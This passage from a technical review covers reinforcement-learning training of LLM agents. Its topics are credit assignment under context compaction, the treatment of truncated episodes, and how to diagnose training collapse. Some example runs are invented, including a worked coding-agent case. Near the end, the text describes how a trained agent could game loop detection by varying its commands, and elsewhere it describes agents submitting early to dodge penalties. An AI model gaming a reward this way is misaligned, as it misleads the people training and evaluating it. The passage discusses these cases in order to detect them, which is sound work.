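SUPO gives the first search the same credit as the last. *Self-Credit* (2026) calls this a uniform-credit objective and lists several alternatives. In one of them, *ECHO* (2026), the agent selects up to eight earlier turns to keep alongside the latest three, instead of writing a summary. When an episode succeeds, the trainer directs credit to the turns the agent selected.

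CompactionRL, by Li, Hou and colleagues, replaces the group of episodes for each task with a single episode and a critic. The critic can give a lower value estimate after a summary that has lost an important detail, which a group mean cannot do.

The advantage of a token comes from generalized advantage estimation, a standard method for PPO. It adds up the changes in the critic's estimate from that token onward and gives later changes less weight:

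$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

$V(x_t)$ is the critic's estimate for the context at token $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that token, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the weights fall.

Compaction creates a problem here because the trainer processes each segment separately and puts the final reward at the end of every one. An action just before the first summary then appears to have produced the reward immediately, although three more windows of work may have followed. CompactionRL corrects for this by discounting the advantage computed within the segment, $A^{\text{loc}}$:

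$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

$N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote after segment $s$. Tool outputs don't count.

Suppose a successful episode has two segments of two tokens each, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. The critic's estimates before the four tokens are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the final reward is 1. The last column treats the episode as one continuous sequence:

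| Token | Without correction | With correction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first segment) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 2 (first segment) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 3 (second segment) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 (second segment) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both tokens in the first segment get too much credit without the correction and slightly too little with it. The correction moves the first token's credit further from the exact value.

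The correction is an approximation because it applies one discount to everything in the segment. That discount is right for the final reward, which came later, but wrong for changes in the critic's estimate within the segment, such as the rise from 0.3 to 0.5 after the first token, which happened immediately. The formula also omits the change in the estimate when the summary replaces the history, which would directly indicate how good the summary was.

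An exact calculation would have to work backward from the last segment to the first. Li, Hou and colleagues use the approximation so that the trainer can process the segments in parallel.

In their real runs, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the response length. They don't specify whether that means the length of the segment or of the whole episode, and the choice matters. For an episode with four segments of 3,000 agent tokens each, the discounts would be:

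| Segment | Tokens written afterwards | Discount if $l$ = 12,000 | Discount if $l$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an agent runs out of budget and fails, the discount also makes the penalty smaller for its early work than for its last window. This partly protects a sensible diagnosis in the first window, but it also means that a success reinforces that diagnosis less.

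### CompactionRL's ablations

Li, Hou and colleagues removed the two corrections one at a time. They also trained a baseline modeled on SUPO. All runs use GLM-4.5-Air, with up to four windows of 80k tokens in evaluation:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |
| Without token-level loss | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
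| Without the cross-segment correction | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |
| SUPO-style baseline | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |

Removing the token-level loss lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.4 points, about 13 of the 200 tasks, and left almost no gain over the untrained model. Removing the cross-segment correction lowered the score by 3.4 points.

Segment-count bias may not explain all of the larger drop. The run took 100 steps with 128 segments each and used 11,092 episodes. If every batch was full, that is only about 1.15 segments per episode, so most training episodes never compacted. Averaging per segment also affects episodes with only one segment, because each token counts for less in a long episode than in a short one. The ablation removes both corrections together, so it supports averaging over tokens but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from compacted episodes.

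The comparison with SUPO needs similar care, because Li, Hou and colleagues reimplemented SUPO. They describe the baseline as using GRPO with one advantage for all segments, but they don't say whether it includes SUPO's mask for exhausted budgets. In Lu and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus test, leaving out that mask lowered the score by nine points. The 4.6-point lead over the baseline on SWE-bench Verified therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the critic.

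SUPO results in other papers can also come from reimplementations. For example, *ContextPilot* (2026) used its own version of SUPO to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 search questions. These models are much smaller than those in the original experiments.

The critic didn't reduce training compute much in this comparison. CompactionRL took 1,472 GPU-hours and the SUPO-style baseline took 1,600, with nearly the same number of episodes and generated tokens. CompactionRL also needs 50 steps of preliminary training for the critic, then two critic updates for every agent update.

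### Why training on summaries can become unstable

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating a summary like any other action makes training unstable. A summary determines what the agent sees afterwards, so an update that changes the summaries also changes the contexts in which the agent acts. If an update makes summaries worse, more episodes fail, and the next update is based on those failures. The paper describes this as a vicious cycle that can end in collapse.

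They overstate the problem when they present this as a violation of a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, because any agent's actions affect what it sees next. A coding agent that opens different files also gets different contexts, and Lu and colleagues' gradient handles summaries without a special assumption. The practical concern is stronger, because a bad summary affects every later turn rather than one tool output, as a bad search does. A small change in the model can therefore have large consequences.

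FoldAct's remedy is a consistency loss. The trainer keeps the full history and computes the probabilities of the agent's tokens twice, once with the summary as context and once with the full history. The loss penalizes the difference between the two, so the agent learns to act after a summary as it would have with the full history.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with and without this loss. Without it, the agent began to write long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, response length stayed at about 1,200–1,400 tokens. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the agent got 29.5% of answers exactly correct with the loss and 26.7% without it. On PopQA, it got 29.0% with the loss and 29.2% without it.

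The consistency loss raised the time per training step from 98 to 934 seconds and peak memory from 85 to 406 GB, even though the trainer used only half of the turns. It also requires the full history to fit in the model's context window. For an agent that works through four 80k-token windows, the model would need a context window of up to 320k tokens, which compaction is supposed to make unnecessary.

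Shao and colleagues also object to giving every token equal weight. If summaries make up 10% of the agent's tokens, they get about 10% of the gradient, although a detail lost from a summary can ruin the rest of the episode. FoldAct therefore computes separate losses for summaries and actions. It adds a reward of 0.2 for a summary used in a successful episode and deducts 0.2 for one written before the agent has found any information.

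CompactionRL, by contrast, gives summary tokens the same weight as all others and has no separate reward for summaries, because a hand-written measure may miss details that matter for continuing. Its ablation offers some evidence against giving short segments extra weight, while Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the separate losses. Until someone tests this directly, equal weight for every token is the better-supported choice. A trainer who wants a stronger signal for summaries can still increase their weight by a fixed factor, which at least doesn't depend on how many times the agent compacted.

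## Recognizing a bad treatment during training and changing it

A treatment that works in one run can ruin another. Masking truncated episodes helped DeepSWE but preceded a collapse in *SWE-Master*. A trainer therefore has to notice a failing treatment during the run, which can be hard to do from the usual training curves. For example, if truncated episodes score −1, the mean reward rises whenever the agent submits more often, even if it solves no additional tasks.

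### The main metric

The number to watch is the share of all evaluation tasks that the agent solves under its deployment limits, with truncated attempts counted as failures. Geng and colleagues use this rule for ScienceIDE-Hard, a benchmark of 85 difficult scientific coding tasks with a one-hour limit each. With every task weighted equally, 37.3% of attempts exhaust their budget, so the rule makes a large difference.

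Leaving truncated attempts out can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. Here is an invented evaluation on 500 tasks:

| Checkpoint | Finished | Solved | Solved, as a share of finished | Solved, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 100 | 450 | 225 | 50% | 45% |
| Update 200 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 36% |

A trainer who looks only at finished attempts would choose the later checkpoint, which solves 45 fewer tasks.

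Grading should match deployment too, so an unsubmitted fix should count only if users would receive it. Attempts that crash because of the server need to be rerun.

Even the way the model picks its next token can matter. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out post-training research. One of them checked how many of its model's answers ran into the output limit, how many of those were loops, and how accurate the finished answers were:

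| Benchmark | Cut off | Loops among the cut-off answers | Accuracy of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66% | 46 of 486 | 76% |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 58% | 238 of 292 | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69% | 331 of 351 | 90% |

On the maths benchmark, most of the cut-off answers were simply too long, while on the other two benchmarks they were mostly loops. In evaluation, the model always picked the most probable next token, but in training it sampled tokens more randomly. The sampled answers rarely looped, so 25 steps of GRPO didn't change the truncation rate in evaluation. The research agent responded by generating a quarter of the training answers the same way as in evaluation.

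The evaluation also has to be large enough. *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 tasks and 2 with 500.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

Most warning signs also have a harmless explanation, so each needs a test before the trainer changes anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Other explanations | Test |
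|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate climbs under masking | The update puts little pressure on the agent to finish | Harder tasks, new limits, slower servers | Run old and new checkpoints on the same tasks with the same limits, and count loops as a share of all episodes |
| Submissions rise under a negative score, but the pass rate stays flat | A wrong patch scores better than truncation | The agent is learning to submit before it learns to solve | Look for positive advantages on wrong patches in groups with no success |
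| Turns per episode fall | The agent submits early to avoid a penalty | It works more efficiently | Compare turns on tasks that both checkpoints solve, and pass rates on tasks that need many turns |
| Tokens per turn fall | A length penalty, or general collapse | Less repetition | Check whether the reasoning still depends on the task |
| Summaries shrink or vanish | The update penalizes them when the budget runs out, or the loss leaves them out | The agent finishes within one window | Force a summary halfway through some evaluation tasks and compare success rates |
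| Training reward rises while evaluation falls | The training average omits truncated episodes, or the limits differ | Overfitting, a faulty grader, a rising bonus for correct format | Score the same episodes with both graders, and measure finishing and solving separately |

The second symptom is easy to mistake for progress. Suppose an agent solves 8% of its tasks throughout, while the share of episodes that end in a submission rises from 60% to 90%. The mean reward rises from −0.32 to −0.02 if truncated episodes score −1, but stays at 0.08 if they score 0.

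A high truncation rate isn't necessarily a fault when the trainer stops episodes on purpose, as in T3, which ends an episode once the agent loses track. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), an earlier version of the T3 paper, the better settings for yes-or-no puzzles and film preferences stopped a fairly high and steady share of episodes. On the circuit puzzle, stopping fewer episodes worked better.

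Signs of a bad treatment can also appear late. Li and colleagues varied the share of truncated programming answers they masked. With more masking, performance rose faster at first but then declined. With less masking, it improved for longer and reached a higher peak, so a short test would have favored heavier masking.

### General collapse and truncation

Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to truncation. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that when small models were trained on simple games, their reasoning often became repetitive before the reward collapsed, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. One of the games, Bandit, lasts a single turn, so a turn limit can't explain the collapse there.

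They recommend watching the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which often fell before the mean reward did. These are the approximate training steps at which the signs appeared with PPO:

| Game | Reward spread | Mean reward | Spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest at 70 | Peaked at 120 | 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Dropped at 40 | Collapsed at 90 | 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapsed at 10 | Collapsed at 10 | 110 |

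The spread gave about 50 steps of warning in the first two games and none in Sokoban. Once the gradient spiked, training was unlikely to recover, so a trainer who sees such a spike should probably return to an earlier checkpoint. Changing the treatment of truncated episodes at that point may be too late.

In the DLER experiments on shortening reasoning, Liu and colleagues found that stricter truncation instead increased the variance of rewards. But the variance doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of collapse, because very frequent truncation makes most rewards equal again. On a task with a 30% success rate, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.46. If truncation lowers the success rate to 5%, the standard deviation falls to 0.22.

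When mean reward falls, it helps to check whether the agent is finishing fewer episodes or solving fewer of those it finishes. In the unmasked run by Geng and colleagues, mean reward fell from a peak of 0.573 to 0.078, and 39% of episodes were truncated by the end. Truncation explains only part of this collapse. Even if every episode had finished at the peak, truncating 39% of them would have reduced the mean reward only to about 0.35. The rest of the drop must have come from worse results in the episodes that finished.

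The treatment could still be the cause, because penalizing truncated episodes can also damage behavior that finished episodes need. The masked run didn't collapse, which suggests that the treatment mattered. To find the cause, a trainer has to restart from an earlier checkpoint and change only the treatment.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes template collapse, which is harder to see. The agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next, but it no longer depends on the task. Entropy, a common measure of how varied the model's output is, can stay high throughout.

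One test finds, for each piece of reasoning in a batch of episodes, the task prompt that makes it most probable under the model. The best match is usually the correct task when the reasoning depends on the task, but if the reasoning has become a template, the matches are no more accurate than chance, which is 1.56% with 64 tasks. In the reported runs, this accuracy fell well before the success rate did.

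Across runs, the best version of this measure had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, while measures of entropy had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. This correlation is only moderate, so a low reading is a reason to inspect the episodes but isn't enough to diagnose a problem. The test may also be too easy for coding agents to pass, since even formulaic reasoning can repeat a file name from the issue.

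Reasoning became shorter in all eight environments that *RAGEN-2* examined, so a drop in tokens per turn doesn't by itself suggest that a length penalty or truncation is the cause.

The paper's explanation is that groups with similar rewards provide little signal about the task, so the update is dominated by other terms in the loss, which keep the model close to its starting point or keep its output varied. Truncation could contribute when every episode in a group runs out of budget and scores 0.

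*RAGEN-2* proposes training only on the groups with the largest reward variance, which improved average scores for every algorithm and model tested. This could backfire if truncated episodes receive a negative score. A group with five wrong patches at 0 and three truncated episodes at −1 has the same standard deviation, 0.48, as a group with five solved tasks at 1 and three wrong patches at 0. The filter would keep both, although training on the first group teaches the agent only to submit. A trainer who uses this filter should compute the variance from test results alone.

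### AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 at four length limits

The best treatment can also change within a single training process. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the length limit in stages and compared overlong filtering with a negative reward for truncated responses. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved maths problems in a single turn rather than acting as an agent.

| Limit | Result |
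|---|---|
| 8K | Filtering clearly helped, and about 30% of responses overflowed at first |
| 16K | Filtering helped less |
| 24K | The two were nearly equal |
| 32K | Training without filtering did better |

They attribute the result at short limits to the negative rewards for so many cut-off responses, which add noise that fades as more responses fit. At 32K, training without the filter made the model more concise, so it used its budget better.

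A filtered model might be expected to catch up if it had more room at evaluation. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this by doubling the output limit for the two models from the last stage. Scores are percentages:

| Last training stage | Evaluation limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without filtering | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
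| With filtering | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without filtering | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The gap narrowed on the maths problems but not on LiveCodeBench v6, where the unfiltered model stayed three points ahead. The maths differences at 64K are small, and according to the paper, an AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points even when averaged over 64 attempts.

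Later stages used harder problems as well as a different length limit, and each began from the model trained with filtering in the previous stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that masking should stop at 24K, or that a run without any filtering would have ended up better.

Each increase in the length limit is a reason to review the treatment, because the episodes that are still truncated are more likely to be stuck in loops. The token counts don't carry over to agents, whose histories also contain tool outputs. If those outputs fill 70% of the history, a 24K window holds only about 7,000 tokens of the agent's own writing.

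The first stage also shows that a fall in evaluation scores can be temporary, so a trainer who judged the stage by its own result would have dropped a useful step. After 1,200 steps at 8K, AIME 2025 accuracy had fallen from 48.4% to 44.6%, and responses had become shorter. Training at 16K then raised accuracy to 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that skipped the 8K stage.

### Open-R1's rising reward and falling evaluations

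lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, kept a public log of attempts in Hugging Face's Open-R1 project to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. The episodes were also single responses. The filter masked every response that lacked an end-of-text token.

When the trainer made four updates on each batch, training was unstable without the filter and mostly stable with it. Even with the filter, the model wrote endless gibberish on some problems, and the share of cut-off responses grew to about 10% before declining.

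A later run with the filter on used about 20,000 problems from the Big-Math dataset. The training reward rose, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, another maths benchmark, first improved and then fell. lewtun suspected that the training problems were too easy or too different from the test problems. Removing the easier ones reduced the decline, and with DAPO's competition problems the reward and the benchmark scores rose together.

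The project later gave a third explanation, batch size. kalomaze quotes its announcement that the collapse went away when the number of problems per batch rose from 32 to 128. But kalomaze reads the published plots differently:

| Problems per batch | Maths benchmark | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | – | Collapsed |
| 64 | Collapsed | Hadn't collapsed |
| 128 | Hadn't collapsed | Possibly starting to collapse |

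If this reading is right, a larger batch didn't consistently help. kalomaze instead suspects that the filter hurt learning on hard problems.

One of lewtun's results is evidence against that suspicion. Responses were longer on the harder subsets, so the filter should have removed more of them and done more harm there, but evaluations improved. This evidence isn't decisive, because the benefit of harder problems could have outweighed any damage from the filter.

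The cause remains unclear because none of these comparisons turned off only the filter. Changing the difficulty, the dataset and the batch size each seemed to help, and more than one of them may have mattered. It would also help to know whether scores fell because answers were unfinished or because they were wrong. If the share of finished answers stayed constant, a lack of pressure to finish would be an unlikely cause.

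A faulty reward can produce the same pattern, so it's worth checking the grader before blaming the mask. Earlier in the project, lewtun found that the grader gave a response full reward whenever it couldn't parse the reference answer, though that bug was fixed before the run described here.

### A 64k coding agent with 35% truncation

The following invented run combines these tests. A coding agent trains with limits of 64k tokens of context and 100 turns, but users will give it 128k tokens and 200 turns. The trainer masks truncated episodes after computing the baseline. Over 50 updates, the truncation rate has climbed from 25% to 35%. In the latest 800 episodes, the agent solved the task in 260, submitted a wrong patch in 260 and hit a limit in 280.

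The trainer draws 100 of the 280 truncated episodes at random and reads the last 20 turns of each, together with the server logs. They fall into three groups:

- In 48 loops, the agent repeats commands without changing any files or learning anything new.
- In 40 productive episodes, it is still editing or finding relevant code.
- In 12 episodes, the log shows an infrastructure fault.

The next step is to find out what more room would have achieved. The software restores the files and history from the cutoff, and the same version of the model continues with both limits doubled. This only works if the software saved the container when the episode stopped. The trainer continues all 40 productive episodes, and 20 of the loops to check the classification:

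| Group | Estimated number in the batch | Continued | Solved | Wrong patch | Cut off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 134 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Productive | 112 | 40 | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| Infrastructure | 34 | – | – | – | – |

Of the 40 productive episodes, 22 succeed. With infrastructure faults excluded, the agent's success rate is about 34% at the training limits and would be about 43% at the deployment limits. The 43% is a rough estimate because, with only 40 productive episodes, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%.

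The trainer now treats each group differently. It repairs the servers and removes episodes that failed because of infrastructure faults before computing the baseline. Episodes that loop stay in the loss with a score of 0, because scoring them −1 could lower the baseline enough to reward wrong patches.

Productive episodes remain masked for now, and the trainer raises the training limits to match deployment. If there isn't enough memory for that, capping large tool outputs may recover some of these episodes. Compaction is another option if the deployed agent will use it too.

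If users also had only 64k tokens and 100 turns, the 22 successful continuations would be failures in practice, and the trainer could instead score them 0 or give partial credit for the files at the cutoff.

Take a group with three solved episodes, two wrong patches and one truncated episode of each kind. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages change as follows:

| Episode | All truncated episodes masked | Separate treatments |
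|---|---|---|
| Solved (3) | +0.63 | +0.57 |
| Wrong patch (2) | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Loop | none | −0.43 |
| Productive | none | none |
| Infrastructure fault | none | none |

The update now discourages the loop, but a masked episode in effect earns the baseline reward, about 0.34 here, while a loop scores 0. If software identifies the loops automatically, the agent can therefore gain by varying its commands just enough to avoid detection. To check for this, the trainer should keep running a small sample of the episodes labeled productive past the cutoff. If their success rate falls over time, the agent may be looping in a way that the software misses.

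Based on the continuations, doubling the limits should reduce the truncation rate to about 19% and raise the share of truncated episodes that are loops from 54% to about 81%. Masking every truncated episode would then mostly protect loops from being penalized, so the trainer can drop the mask and score all truncated episodes 0, except those caused by infrastructure faults.

Before committing to the change, the trainer should restart from a checkpoint saved before the truncation rate began to climb and run the old and new treatments side by side with the same limits. The trainer should evaluate both at 128k tokens and 200 turns. With 200 tasks and one attempt each, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, so a four-point lead could easily be chance. The comparison should run well past the first peak, because the heavier mask may lead early.
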